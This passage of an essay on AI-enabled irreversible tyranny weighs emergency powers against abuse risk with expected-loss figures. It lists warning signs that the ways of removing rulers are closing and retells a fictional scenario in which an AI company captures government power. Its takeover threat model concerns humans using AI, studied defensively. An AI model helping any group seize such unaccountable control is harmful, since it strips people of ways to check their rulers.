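The first mistake is to call ordinary repression existential. If people believe that a surveillance state threatens humanity's whole future, they may accept emergency powers they would otherwise reject. Suppose governments respond to scenario A, which threatens at most 1 per cent of the future, by creating a world body with the power to monitor and disarm every country. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a harsh tyrant permanently captures that body, the expected loss is nearly 5 per cent of the future, about five times the most that could be lost in scenario A.

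Caplan estimates that a single world government would make lasting tyranny far more likely. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by such a government could not move somewhere better, and argues that the world can solve its problems without one.

Exaggerated warnings can also start a struggle for power. 80,000 Hours worries that if everyone expects someone else to seize control, some people may try to do it first. Publishing detailed accounts of how a small group could take over might give ambitious people ideas. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly for now.

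The opposite mistake is to treat repression that is becoming irreversible as ordinary repression. Past dictatorships have usually ended within decades, but this is a reason to wait only if people will still be able to act later. Strikes and uprisings may achieve nothing once AI does the work and the fighting.

The right response depends on how much harm each measure would do, as well as how likely the danger is. Suppose a coup like the one in scenario B would do 57 points of harm if the group's AI is far ahead of its rivals', and almost none otherwise. Emergency powers would prevent half of that harm, but would do 5 points of harm whether or not the AI was far ahead, because someone might abuse them. They would be worth having only if the chance that it was far ahead was above about 18 per cent (5 ÷ 28.5). An equally effective measure that did only 0.1 points of harm would be worth taking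 even if the chance was 0.4 per cent.

People who are unsure how serious the danger is should begin with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. These include independent inspections, protection for employees who report abuses, and emergency laws that expire unless a legislature renews them. A would-be dictator would also find it hard to misuse inspections and disclosure rules. Such measures may not stop a determined group, but they can show whether stronger action is necessary. They also make it less likely that people who fear tyranny will adopt policies that lead to it.

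### Signs that a way back is closing

Cruelty is a poor sign of permanence, because a completely secure government may not need it. It is more useful to look at whether people still have ways to remove or restrain their rulers. Several signs would be visible from outside, at least in part:

- Police forces and armies no longer need people, so no human can refuse an order. In 2025, 80,000 Hours cited a forecast that gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030.
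- The government no longer needs people's work or taxes. A strike has little effect, and most public revenue comes from a few AI companies.
- No rival power can resist. Other countries have fallen far behind in AI and weapons, or have promised never to interfere.
- Nobody outside the ruling group has independent access to strong AI. Courts, legislatures, journalists and foreign governments cannot check what the rulers' systems are doing.
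- People cannot find out what is happening. The same group controls the AI systems that write the news, advise officials and answer citizens' questions.
- Formal powers stop working. A court still issues rulings and a legislature still votes, but neither has changed an important decision for years.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions that Anthropic, an AI company, voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which some forecasters took as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict. Keeping such a model from the public may be wise, but it becomes a warning sign if courts, outside inspectors and other countries have nothing comparable.

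A fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours shows how the signs might appear without a coup. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI automates its own research, and the government puts all the country's AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and only people with the right connections can use the best AI. The president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI, but gives up when the council's economic models predict disaster if he succeeds. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and nearly everything people read has passed through systems that company executives control.

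The president's defeat is the clearest warning in this story, because the president has legal authority, tries to use it and fails. Anyone watching only for visible military force would miss it.

The first signs can look unimportant because the remaining ways of ending a regime make up for those already lost. Suppose a harsh world regime could end in three independent ways: its officials turn against it, its people revolt, or a region breaks away and becomes a rival. If each has a 40 per cent chance of freeing people, the escape probability is about 78 per cent and the expected loss is about 21 points.

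| Ways out that remain | Escape probability | Expected loss | Counts at α = 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 78% | about 21 | No |
| Two | 64% | about 34 | No |
| One | 40% | 57 | Yes |
| None | 0% | 95 | Yes |

Losing the first way out adds about 14 points to the expected loss, losing the second adds about 23, and losing the last adds 38. The regime becomes an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold while people still have one way out and a 40 per cent chance of using it, so if they wait to raise the alarm until escape looks impossible, they will be too late.
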